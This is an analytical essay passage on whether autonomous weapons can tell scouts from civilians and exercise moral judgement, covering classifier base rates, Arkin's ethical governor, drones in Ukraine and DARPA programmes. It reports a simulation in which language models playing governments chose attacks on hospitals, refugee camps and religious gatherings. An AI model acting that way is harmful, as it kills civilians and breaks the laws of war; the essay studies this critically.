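### Knowing what is normal

The men suspected the girl partly because she was herding badly, which they could see only by comparing her with other goatherds. A machine could measure her path exactly and count how often she turned her head, but it would also need information about how other goatherds behave to compare with those measurements.

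Long surveillance can supply some of this. Scharre describes drone crews who watch a target for days or weeks to learn his "patterns of life". A camera above the valley for a month could have recorded where and at what hour each family grazed its animals, and it might have shown that this child never took goats up that slope. The Rangers, who had arrived in the night, knew nothing so specific. But the camera could hardly have recorded how the village's children behave when armed foreigners are sitting above it, which would have been the most useful comparison. The girl behaved unusually because the Rangers were there, and she would have done so whether or not she was a scout.

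Normal behaviour also varies between valleys, and enemies can imitate it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre warns that AI systems tend to fail badly in situations that their rules or training data do not cover. People make this worse by assuming that a machine that does one task well can do a similar one. Early users of self-driving features saw their cars stay in lane and trusted them to drive safely, and some died when the cars hit concrete barriers or parked vehicles. Scharre expects weapons to perform worse in war than in peacetime tests, because the enemy will do things that the testers did not think of. For example, if the Taliban learned that a machine was looking for unconvincing goatherds, their scouts would presumably imitate goatherds more carefully.

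### Intention, and the detail that does not fit

A machine might correctly report that a man is crouching behind a rock and talking, but fail to infer why. Scharre concluded that the man he was watching was not a scout when he realised the man was singing, which a scout would hardly do. Petrov, the Soviet watch officer, doubted the five missiles on his screen because a real attack was unlikely to involve so few. Each man noticed something that would be unlikely if the threat were real. Nobody had told them to look for it, and a checklist of hostile signs would not have helped because it would not have included details like singing.

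Engineers could try to train a classifier to pick up such clues from recordings of scouts and herders. Someone would first have to label each recording, and armies often never learn the right label, as with the man on the mountain. Worse, if soldiers kill a harmless man and report him as an enemy, the engineers may use him as an example of an enemy. The classifier would then repeat the soldiers' mistake, and engineers who tested it against the same records would count the mistake as a correct answer.

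### Twenty-five flags and five scouts

Suppose engineers overcome all this and build a good classifier. It is applied to 1,000 people, five of whom are scouts, and correctly labels 95% of the scouts and 98% of everyone else.

- **Scouts flagged:** 0.95 × 5 = 4.75
- **Innocent people flagged:** 0.02 × 995 = 19.9

The classifier flags about 25 people, and about 20 of them are innocent, so an army that shot everyone it flagged would kill about four innocent people for every scout. The classifier correctly classifies 98% of the people it observes, but a person it flags has only a 19% chance of being a scout because hostile people are rare, as they were among the drivers at the checkpoint.

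The best remedy is evidence of a different kind. Suppose a receiver picks up a transmission from 80% of scouts but from only 1% of other people, since few herders there own a radio. If the machine flags only people whom both tests identify as scouts, it flags 3.8 scouts and 0.2 innocent people. Then 95% of those flagged are scouts, but the machine misses about one scout in four.

Combining the two tests works only if they fail for different reasons. A second image classifier trained on the same pictures would probably make many of the same mistakes, leaving most of the 20 innocent people on the list. The radio test is also much weaker where phones are common. If half of all innocent people are transmitting something, about ten of them stay on the list with the 3.8 scouts, and the scouts' share of the list drops to 28%.

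Information about the area helps too. If informants establish that 50 of the 1,000 people are scouts, the original classifier flags 47 or 48 scouts and 19 innocent people, so 71% of its flags are correct. Longer observation can also help, as it did when Scharre kept listening.

The army could also use the flags to prompt a second look. Three tired men on a summit would benefit from knowing which 25 people in 1,000 to check again, even if most turned out to be harmless. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that lookouts are hard to detect, and suggests that a conservatively programmed weapon would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. Such a weapon would probably have spared both the goatherd and the girl. It would also have let many real scouts go, and any soldiers nearby would have had to bear the risk, as the Rangers did.

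### Surrender and wounds

Intention also matters when an enemy surrenders. A camera can detect raised hands or a white flag, but Sparrow argues that a machine would need to do more. In his analysis, a soldier who surrenders intends to stop fighting, to put himself under the enemy's control, and to signal this so plainly that it would be unreasonable to miss. The accepted signals vary between countries and kinds of unit. A tank crew, for example, may turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on top of the vehicle.

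Some soldiers only pretend to surrender, which the law of war forbids as perfidy. A weapon that ignored raised hands would kill people who had surrendered, but if it broke off its attack whenever it detected them, enemy soldiers would raise their hands until it left and then pick up their rifles. Learning from experience would not solve the problem, because the machine would still have to infer what the soldiers intended. Suppose soldiers raise their hands, the machine holds fire, and they start shooting. When they raise their hands again, attacking them would be justified only if they had meant to deceive the machine the first time and meant to do so again.

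Sparrow also argues that even a sincere surrender to a drone causes difficulty, because a drone can't take prisoners. If no troops are near enough to collect them, soldiers who surrender may be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time. If armies came to expect this, they might treat every surrender to a machine as a trick, which he thinks would be disastrous.

The philosopher Nathan Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law protects someone who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to read minds. Laying down a weapon and raising both hands is a visible pattern, and it leaves the person less able to do harm. Wood says machines can reliably recognise such patterns, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns can issue spoken warnings and recognise several signs of surrender.

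This answer works well in ordinary cases. It is less helpful with the insurgents in Baghdad who threw down their weapons and ran, since they made only half of the usual gesture of surrender. It also doesn't remove the problem of perfidy, although a machine with no soldiers nearby could hold fire for as long as a person's hands stayed up. Some people feigning surrender would escape or destroy the machine, which would be acceptable if only equipment were lost.

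Soldiers could carry electronic beacons that signal surrender to machines. Sparrow thinks that ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles could plausibly have them, but that insurgents never would. An army that relied on beacons to recognise surrender would also endanger anyone who had lost their beacon.

Sparrow considers three standards for how reliable the machine must be: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He does not choose among them. The first standard may not be very demanding, given how soldiers have treated some prisoners.

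Wounds are harder to assess because they involve no agreed signal. A badly wounded soldier may keep shooting, and an unhurt one may play dead. Scharre points out that a rule against attacking motionless people would protect soldiers who are pretending, but not those who are out of the fight and still moving. Wood applies the Rendulic rule, which judges soldiers on the information they had, so the law expects more of an attacker who is close by. Infantry clearing a trench may hear a man screaming, while a pilot passing overhead cannot. The users of a drone hovering a few metres above the trench with a good camera are in a position more like the infantry's, so they would have less excuse for missing an obvious wound.

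### The firefight in Diyala

Scharre tests the idea that gunfire is the least ambiguous sign of hostile intent against a battle he saw in Iraq's Diyala province during the American "surge" of 2007–2008, while working with US advisers to Iraqi troops. They had gone to a town centre where Iraqi police were reportedly fighting al-Qaeda, and the shooting stopped as they arrived. Iraqi soldiers were dragging a wounded civilian to safety when someone fired from a rooftop, hitting a soldier, and the civilian was killed. The soldiers shot back, and people out of sight down the street fired too.

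The crews of American Apache helicopters were about to attack the rooftop but called it off because the men there looked like friendly forces from the air. Word then came that the people down the street were probably Iraqi police, including auxiliaries without uniforms. As the shooting died down, men in civilian clothes ran off carrying AK-47s. They could have been police, insurgents or both, since some Iraqi police took part in sectarian killings. Scharre never learned what happened to the man who shot the soldier.

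Scharre says that a weapon programmed to "shoot back if fired upon" would certainly attack its own side in a war like this. He is right about the rule, but the Iraqi soldiers had followed it too, and their American advisers had to yell at them to stop. The battle is therefore better evidence against the rule than against machines. The helicopter crews held fire because they could see the street from another angle. Several machines could also share views from different angles, perhaps faster than people can over a radio, but someone would still have to tell them that the police had brought auxiliaries in civilian clothes.

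Scharre writes that during his year in Iraq, he could never look down his rifle and say for certain that the person he saw was an insurgent. A machine in his place, programmed to fire only when certain that its target was an insurgent, would not have fired that year.

### What weapons in Ukraine recognise

Most of the AI on drones in Ukraine does only a small part of this work, because it tracks a target that the pilot has already identified. It is there mainly to cope with jamming. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands, and they cut the links between drones and their pilots. Usually, the pilot clicks on a target and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails, which the Kyiv Independent compares to the focus tracking on a good camera. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training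 AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026) describes software that locks on to vehicles or soldiers for the last few hundred metres. According to the newsletter Trench Art, such guidance spread widely among small quadcopters in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

Other systems recognise targets on their own. Some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then identify military equipment on the final approach (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian units already use to strike targets. People still make most decisions to attack. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls human oversight critical,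 and a Ukrainian drone programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* speaks of "task-level autonomy".

The drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described one exception to *New Scientist* in June 2026, in remarks reproduced in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026). He said that in a single test two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front, then searched for targets and attacked them with no video link to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* reports that drones with human pilots later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and that nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose their targets compared with human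 pilots. The account comes from the man who supplied the technology. If it is accurate, the drones had to find targets but not judge them, because the people who chose the area had already decided that everyone in it was an enemy, and even a soldier trying to surrender there would have been killed.

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student, near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian commanders and investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the area and that it then picked its own target, most likely propane tanks. They based this on wreckage from this and other strikes, which contained small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia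 does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

If the investigators are right, the software may have recognised what its makers trained it to recognise. Developers usually train such systems on thousands of images in broad categories, such as "military truck" or "person". The "person" category would include the goatherd, the girl and any Taliban fighter.

### What large models can add

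Some of the best-known doubts about what machines can perceive and infer are based on older technology. In 2015, Sparrow wrote that even the most sophisticated computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time across a range of environments. In 2018, Scharre wrote that AI could identify the objects in a picture but not connect them to understand the whole scene. He also wrote that no foreseeable technology could understand human intent well enough for a confusing ground war.

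Today's large vision-language models, which process images and text and respond in text, can make many such connections. Given a description of a child who circles a patrol and keeps looking at it, such a model can suggest that she is a scout, offer innocent explanations, and identify evidence that would distinguish these possibilities. That covers much of what the older systems could not do. But a fluent explanation is poor evidence of accuracy, and it does not show how often the model would be right about real people.

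In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez similarly suggested to Scharre that a language model might have understood the stakes and reasoned as Petrov did. Scharre replied that it might, but asked how reliably it would do so. Nobody has data from a real surprise nuclear attack to train or test the model on, and its stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. He is also cautious about using reasoning models to decide who is a combatant.

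Data is less scarce for scouts than for nuclear attacks, because armies encounter scouts far more often. But a fair test would need recordings of people whose identity was later confirmed, including many ordinary herders. Scharre's patrols would make a bad test because he and others have told the stories so often that a large model has probably been trained on accounts of how they ended.

Scharre suggests a more modest use, in which people ask the model for arguments that an alarm is false and then check them. A model used this way could have reminded the Predator crew in Uruzgan that most Afghans pray. The crew could still have ignored it, as they ignored the analysts in Florida.

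A jammed drone cannot reach the data centres that run the largest models, so it has to rely on the computer it carries. IBTimes Australia describes a Russian drone with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module that performs 67 trillion operations a second. That is plenty for finding trucks in a video, and modules of this class can run a compact vision-language model. But they have far too little memory for the largest models, and a drone closing on a target has only seconds to use the answer. A large model's ability to draw inferences from video is therefore a poor guide to what a small attack drone can infer at the front.

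### The advantage of having nothing to lose

A machine may need to infer less than a soldier because it can take more risks to gather evidence. Scharre had to consider that the goatherd might kill Nick or Johnny. A robot on its own could have gone up to the man and looked at his hands, called to him in Pashto, or waited to see whether he would shoot first. If he turned out to be hostile, its owners would lose only a robot, so they could demand much stronger evidence before it fired. This is probably the best reason to think that a machine could spare more innocent people than soldiers do, even if it understood people less well.

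The advantage largely disappears when the machine is protecting soldiers. Approaching can also spoil the evidence. A herder who hears a drone coming will probably stop singing, and he may run, which could make him look guilty. Many current drones are also badly suited to waiting. The quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's test flew for about ten minutes before they began to search, and small quadcopters have little battery life to spare.

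Scharre accepts that robots can take more risks and so be more careful about firing, but he points out that this is because the soldier is out of danger. A remote-controlled robot has the same advantage, and its operator can also judge the context, so Scharre thinks the ideal robotic weapon would keep a human involved. This reply is hard to answer in the case of the Afghan mountain, because American crews were already flying drones over Afghanistan by remote control, and someone watching through a camera could have waited for the song as easily as a machine could. But the operator might have been impatient, as the crew in Uruzgan was, whereas engineers can programme a machine to wait.

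Remote control is less practical in Ukraine. Sparrow notes that a weapon that needs permission for every attack cannot work without communications or react faster than its operator, and those two abilities are among the main reasons to build autonomous weapons. Remote control also takes more people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says that 10,000 remotely controlled drones need 10,000 people to fly them, whereas one person could launch a swarm of 100 autonomous ones. An army with a working communications link might therefore still prefer a large model to human operators.

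A link good enough to send video to a large remote model can usually send the same video to a person, and jamming cuts the drone off from both. The strongest case for letting a weapon decide alone is therefore likely to involve a small drone with a modest computer and a few minutes of battery left, which is poorly equipped to tell a goatherd from a scout.

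## Could moral judgement be built into a weapon?

Even a machine that recognised the girl's radio would need something to stop it from shooting her, because the law may have permitted the shot. Engineers could write rules into the weapon, which they tried first, or train it on examples of how people decide.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor", built with US Army funding. Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept their speed within safe limits. His version is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It blocks the attack unless all of these conditions hold:

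1. **Authority.** People have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. **Identification.** The sensors have classified the target with a certainty above a threshold that people chose before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot may move to get a better view.
3. **Prohibitions.** The attack breaks none of the rules on a list, such as those against hitting hospitals or firing outside the mission area.
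4. **Obligations.** The rules of engagement positively require the attack, for instance because they order the robot to engage enemy convoys.
5. **Limited harm.** The software can find a weapon and a release point that keep the harm to bystanders acceptable for a target of that importance.

Scharre imagines a machine that shoots every lawful target. Arkin's governor avoids that mistake because the fourth condition makes it hold fire unless someone has ordered that kind of attack.

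For the fifth condition, the software starts with the most effective weapon and looks for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it does not fire. A table sets the harm allowed according to the target's importance. The robot may harm no bystanders when attacking a target of the lowest importance, but it may do "high" collateral damage when attacking one of the highest. Arkin and his colleagues called these values purely hypothetical.

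In one test on a simulated unmanned aircraft, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

The software did not check whether a smaller weapon could have spared the taxi, because it stops searching once it finds a weapon that passes. In the simulation, a missile had a 20% chance of destroying such a convoy and the bomb had a 90% chance, so the bomb may have been the better choice. But whoever filled in the table, not the governor, has to decide whether that difference is worth the lives of the people in the taxi.

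Arkin later added an "ethical adaptor" modelled on guilt. After an attack, the software compares the harm to bystanders with its earlier estimate, and if the harm was worse, it raises a number representing guilt. As the number passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons, and eventually of all its weapons, for the rest of the mission. This is a sensible response to bad estimates, but it doesn't change the robot's definition of harm.

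Arkin believes that robots built this way could obey the laws of war better than most soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear. It has no anger or fear, it can combine information from many sensors quickly, and it need not share the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. This is a serious argument, given how some soldiers have behaved.

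Arkin's prototype supports only a small part of the claim that moral judgement could be built into a weapon. He and his colleagues assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, which they called a major assumption of their research. Their tests show that software can apply a rule about hospitals once the hospital has been identified for it. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that military lawyers would receive a message to review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from attacking illegally. He did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

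### Running the girl through the governor

Suppose an armed robot with Arkin's governor had been on the hillside and had correctly worked out that the girl was reporting the team's position. None of the prohibitions in the tests would have protected her, since she was not in a hospital or a cemetery. Her life would have depended on the fourth condition, and therefore on the robot's orders. If those orders had been to engage anyone helping an attack on the patrol, the robot would have gone on to choose a weapon.

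At that point the governor would not have blocked the shot. The girl was the target, so her death would not count as harm to a bystander. Nobody else was close to her, so the table would permit the attack even if she were a target of the lowest importance. The robot's guilt level would not rise afterwards either, because it would have correctly estimated that the shot would harm no bystanders.

An engineer who knew the story could add a rule against shooting children. The table below shows how different versions of the rule handle three cases, assuming the robot has orders to engage anyone helping an attack and makes no mistakes about the facts.

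| Rule added | Girl of six with a radio | Boy of fifteen firing a rifle | Girl of six carrying a bomb towards soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Never attack anyone under 18 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Never attack anyone under 15 | Holds fire | Fires | Holds fire |
| Never attack anyone under 15 who is unarmed | Holds fire | Fires | Fires |

Every version of the rule protects the girl with the radio. A limit of eighteen also protects the boy, but it endangers the soldiers he is shooting at and gives armed groups a reason to recruit teenagers. A limit of fifteen removes that problem in his case, but his protection then depends on whether he has turned fifteen, which the robot would have to guess from his height and face. Whatever makes a child less responsible than an adult fades gradually over several years, so any fixed age limit will be wrong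 for some children on both sides of it.

Many soldiers would accept the last version's answers in all three cases. It does worse with the Flower Girl in Iraq, who carried ammunition to insurgents. The Americans at the outpost never shot her, but the robot would if the engineer counted ammunition as a weapon. The rule would also make the robot kill the girl with the bomb too quickly. She may not know what she is carrying, and she might stop if somebody shouted at her.

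The engineer could add a rule that the robot may shoot a child only if nothing else will save the soldiers. This is a good rule, and it works for both girls. But to apply it, the robot would have to identify alternatives, such as shouting, blocking the path or moving the soldiers back, and estimate whether each would work. The robot would still lack most of the judgement needed to follow the rule.

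### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that no amount of patching would enable an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement. John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), sets out their argument in two premises: an autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, and people cannot do that.

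Purves and his colleagues focus mostly on the second premise. They cite McDowell, who thought that any set of moral rules, however subtle, would eventually give an answer that strikes a decent person as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that moral judgement does not rest on general principles at all. Purves and his colleagues also cite philosophers who favour rules. John Stuart Mill accepted that nearly every rule of conduct needs exceptions. Brad Hooker thinks that acts are right if the best set of rules would allow them, but he says that people need sensitivity and imagination to tell whether a rule applies. The case of the girl and the bomb is consistent with these views about the limits of rules.

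The first premise is weaker. Every computer follows instructions, but the instructions need not be moral principles. Danaher points out that engineers can have a machine infer its own principles from a large set of cases. In a modern language model, the instructions mostly tell the computer how to multiply and add numbers. The model learned those numbers from text, and nobody wrote a rule about children into them. McDowell's claim that people cannot capture morality in a code leaves open whether a machine could learn to judge without one.

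Purves and his colleagues had in mind weapons with narrow abilities, which could not play chess or hold a conversation, but they believed their argument would hold for all future AI. They relied partly on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long argued that explicit rules could not reproduce human intuition. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs of his time, but his argument is much less convincing against systems that learn from examples, as large language models do. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. The same reply applies if those restrictions are written rules.

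Danaher also considers whether the argument matters if the machine makes fewer mistakes. He imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough advantage in accuracy could outweigh their objection. Their main reply is a separate argument that a soldier should also act for the right reasons.

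Some computer scientists have looked for a mathematical limit instead. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine a reformed villain who has written the software for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is safe and detain her if any input would make it send a train into a group of workers. The robot can read the whole program, and a right answer exists, but no algorithm can give the right answer for every program she might have written.

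The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose such a predictor existed. A programmer could then write a new program that runs the predictor on its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor cannot exist.

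The mathematics is correct but has little bearing on weapons. Englert and his colleagues admit that the case is artificial, and they do not claim that a human guard would do better. The result rules out only a method that works for every program. The robot could still check many particular programs, and a railway could refuse any software that nobody could verify. Their simpler cases are more relevant. In one, a guard sees the villain pulling a switch to send a trolley into some workers and shoots her, not knowing that the switch has rusted solid. Scharre might have made a similar mistake about the goatherd for lack of information, a problem that affects people and machines alike.

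### Knowing the rules and following them

A language model has at least one clear advantage over Arkin's governor. People have written a great deal about children in war, and a model trained on that writing doesn't depend on an engineer having anticipated a girl with two goats. How well such models decide is a separate question.

Language models can accurately answer questions about the written rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Each question had three answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored 95.4%, and the worst scored 81.1%. Most of these models were small or old, so the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do at least as well.

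One of the questions describes a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Other questions concern paperwork, such as who must answer an inquiry about an officer's financial disclosure. The models did worse on the treatment of prisoners and on what Johns and colleagues call operational moral reasoning, but even there the correct answers were in the text.

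In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined the actions models chose in 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, attacks on military targets, and attacks on a refugee camp, a hospital and a religious gathering.

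| Model | Simulations with at least one attack on a civilian target | Average number of such attacks per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 |

The models also chose more harmful attacks as the wars went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty figure based on real attacks. The average figure for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

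These attacks were rare among the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns could take 252 actions, so civilian attacks made up about 1.4% of the possible total for Llama 3.1 and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5. No rate of deliberately bombing refugee camps is acceptable, but the models were acting as governments, some with aggressive aims, and the game offered them war crimes as ordinary moves. Drinkall did not run the same game with human players, so it is hard to say whether people would have done better. Newer models have also overtaken the ones he tested.

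Both studies tested GPT-4o. It was joint best at stating the rules, yet it attacked a civilian target in about a third of its simulated wars. The two results do not contradict each other, because Drinkall's game was very different from an exam, but they show that a high score on the rules is poor evidence of how a model will act. The same is true of people, since the Australian soldiers accused of killing prisoners presumably knew it was illegal.

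### What DARPA set out to measure

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, has paid for two attempts to make machine ethics measurable. It announced one of them in January 2024, in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). ASIMOV is meant to produce tests, not weapons. The tests would measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. DARPA compares these measures with the readiness levels that engineers already use to describe how mature a technology is.

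Researchers in the programme have to break down the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which are that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, into things that a tester can observe. They then run weapon software through simulated scenes that get steadily harder, with changes in orders, civilians close to the target or enemies who pretend to surrender. DARPA set targets for the tests themselves:

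- **Coverage** is the share of situations that the test can score at all. If it can score 800 out of 1,000, coverage is 80%. The target was 80% after the first year and 95% after the second.
- **Repeatability** is how often the test gives the correct score when testers make small changes to a situation. The target was 68% and then 95%.

A test could meet both targets and still measure the wrong thing, just as a badly marked ruler gives the same wrong length every time. Repeatability also depends on somebody deciding which changes are small. Switching from a camera to a radar should not affect a scene's difficulty. When a man stops talking and starts singing, the sound changes only slightly, but on the mountain that change settled whether Scharre should shoot.

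DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. *REBAR* (2026), whose full title describes an ethical benchmark for autonomy readiness, had DARPA funding and is probably a product of the ASIMOV programme. So far the public record mainly shows what ASIMOV was supposed to measure, and does not yet establish that anyone can reliably quantify ethical difficulty.

The other programme, In the Moment, began from the idea that there may be no right answer to measure against. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) noted that two experienced leaders might decide differently in the same situation. The researchers therefore asked whether an AI could decide as a particular trusted person would. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the aim as building software that shares the main decision-making traits of trusted people, for use in battlefield triage, where casualties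 are sorted by who gets treated first.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes one way of doing this. Each scenario comes with several possible decisions, and the researchers labelled each decision by the trait it expresses, such as high or low aversion to risk. A model does well if it picks the risk-averse option when asked to act as a risk-averse person would, so scoring it doesn't require anyone to judge whether that option is right.

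In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a paper from the programme, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured four traits in 64 American military medical staff, including how far they favour patients from their own unit and how far they hold patients responsible for their own injuries. The participants then saw decisions by AI systems that resembled them to different degrees. When they had to choose between an AI matched to them and an unmatched one, they handed the decision to the matched one 85% of the time.

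Medics also trusted an AI more if it decided as they did, but the correlations were weak (0.22 and 0.23), so similarity accounted for only about 5% of the differences in trust. I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* described a plan to include a human professional in the blind comparison. McVay and colleagues report comparisons only between AI systems, so their results do not show whether medics would prefer the AI to a colleague.

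British medics took part in a similar trial in October 2025. They learned only afterwards that an AI had made the decisions they were reviewing. The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, described the trial in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026 but had not yet released its findings. In the United States, the second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, published by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the phase's focus as letting people delegate high-stakes decisions to AI without a human overseeing each one, and lists extending the approach to cybersecurity among the remaining challenges.

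People can trust an AI that shares their faults. A medic who strongly prefers to treat his own unit might gladly delegate to an AI that copied this preference, but the AI could break the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first. The problem would be worse with a weapon matched to one of the many soldiers in the 2006 Iraq survey who did not agree that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Armies have to find a good decision-maker before In the Moment can help them copy one.

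### Proportionality

The rule of proportionality is probably the hardest part of the law to build into a machine. Deciding whether an attack would do excessive harm requires comparing civilian deaths with military advantage, not just establishing facts such as whether a building is a hospital. No treaty says how many deaths a given advantage would justify. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian deaths against military advantage differently.

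David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thinks moral judgement could be built into a weapon. In 2014 he chaired a commission which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to respect distinction and proportionality. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published by Engelsberg Ideas and adapted from a June 2026 talk, he says recent AI has changed his mind. He describes the decision as a trade-off between military effect, civilian harm, confidence and time. Commanders would set the weights, the machine would apply them, and a log would let others check the result. He does not claim that the machine would be a moral agent.

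Omand is right that a written weight is easier to examine than a decision a frightened soldier made in three seconds. But he is optimistic because new AI systems can learn, and what they learn is not a short list of weights that a commander can read. If a commander sets an explicit weight for each civilian life, the final step of the decision is a formula much like Arkin's table, and the new AI mainly supplies better estimates for it. If the machine instead learns from examples how to balance lives, the log may record its decision but not the factors it weighed.

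*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes instead that an autonomous weapon could run many simulated scenarios with different levels of proportionality and of protection for its own side, derive the weights automatically and then decide whether to fire. That would save commanders some work, but no commander would have chosen how many civilians to risk for the sake of a soldier, which is the decision Omand wants a person to be responsible for.

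A simpler option is a casualty limit. Armies already impose such limits on their own personnel. Marc Garlasco, who selected targets at the Pentagon in 2003, later said that during the invasion of Iraq a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. A machine could obey a limit without weighing lives against anything else, if it could estimate how many people would die.

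A fixed limit on civilian deaths differs from a proportionality test, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one machine may attack only if expected civilian deaths are three or fewer. Another has no fixed limit, but scores the military advantage of each target and allows up to one expected civilian death per point.

| Target | Military advantage | Expected civilian deaths | Machine with a limit of three | Machine that weighs |
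|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply truck | 1 | 2 | Attacks | Holds fire |
| Headquarters | 10 | 6 | Holds fire | Attacks |

The two machines make different choices about both targets. The one with the limit kills two people for a truck that may not be worth it, which could be unlawful even though the machine followed its instructions. The one that weighs may choose better both times, but only if its scores are right. The value of a headquarters depends on what the enemy is planning and what the machine's own side will do next. If the staff moved out that morning, destroying the building brings almost no advantage, and a small drone with a jammed radio link is unlikely to have that information.

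So a limit works best as a cap on a decision a human has already made. A commander decides that this headquarters, today, is worth at most three civilian lives, and the machine calls off the attack if it detects more people than that. The machine has to count people, which is hard inside a building, but it does not have to judge what their lives are worth. In the Iraq example, too, humans still decided whether to attack once the limit was reached, but the decision passed to someone more senior.

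Even a simple limit involves choices that are easy to miss. An attack with a 10% chance of killing 30 people has the same expected number of deaths as one that is certain to kill three, but a commander may well accept one and not the other. A limit per attack also doesn't cap the total, so a hundred attacks that each stay within a limit of three could kill 300 people. And a machine would apply a limit of 20 as reliably as a limit of three, so a limit restrains a weapon only as much as the people who set it want. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike.

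### Passing a test when good judges disagree

If experienced officers disagree about proportionality, evaluators can't simply mark a machine's answers right or wrong. They could instead measure how often the machine agrees with the officers, but average agreement can be very misleading.

Suppose testers show 100 cases to a panel of respected officers, who all agree in 60 cases and split evenly in the other 40. A machine that gets the 60 clear cases right and chooses at random in the rest will agree with any one officer about 80 times. A second machine that agrees with one particular officer in all 40 disputed cases but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong will also agree with him 80 times. The scores match even though the first machine stays within the range of reasonable opinion and the second makes 20 choices that the whole panel would reject, which might include shooting the girl.

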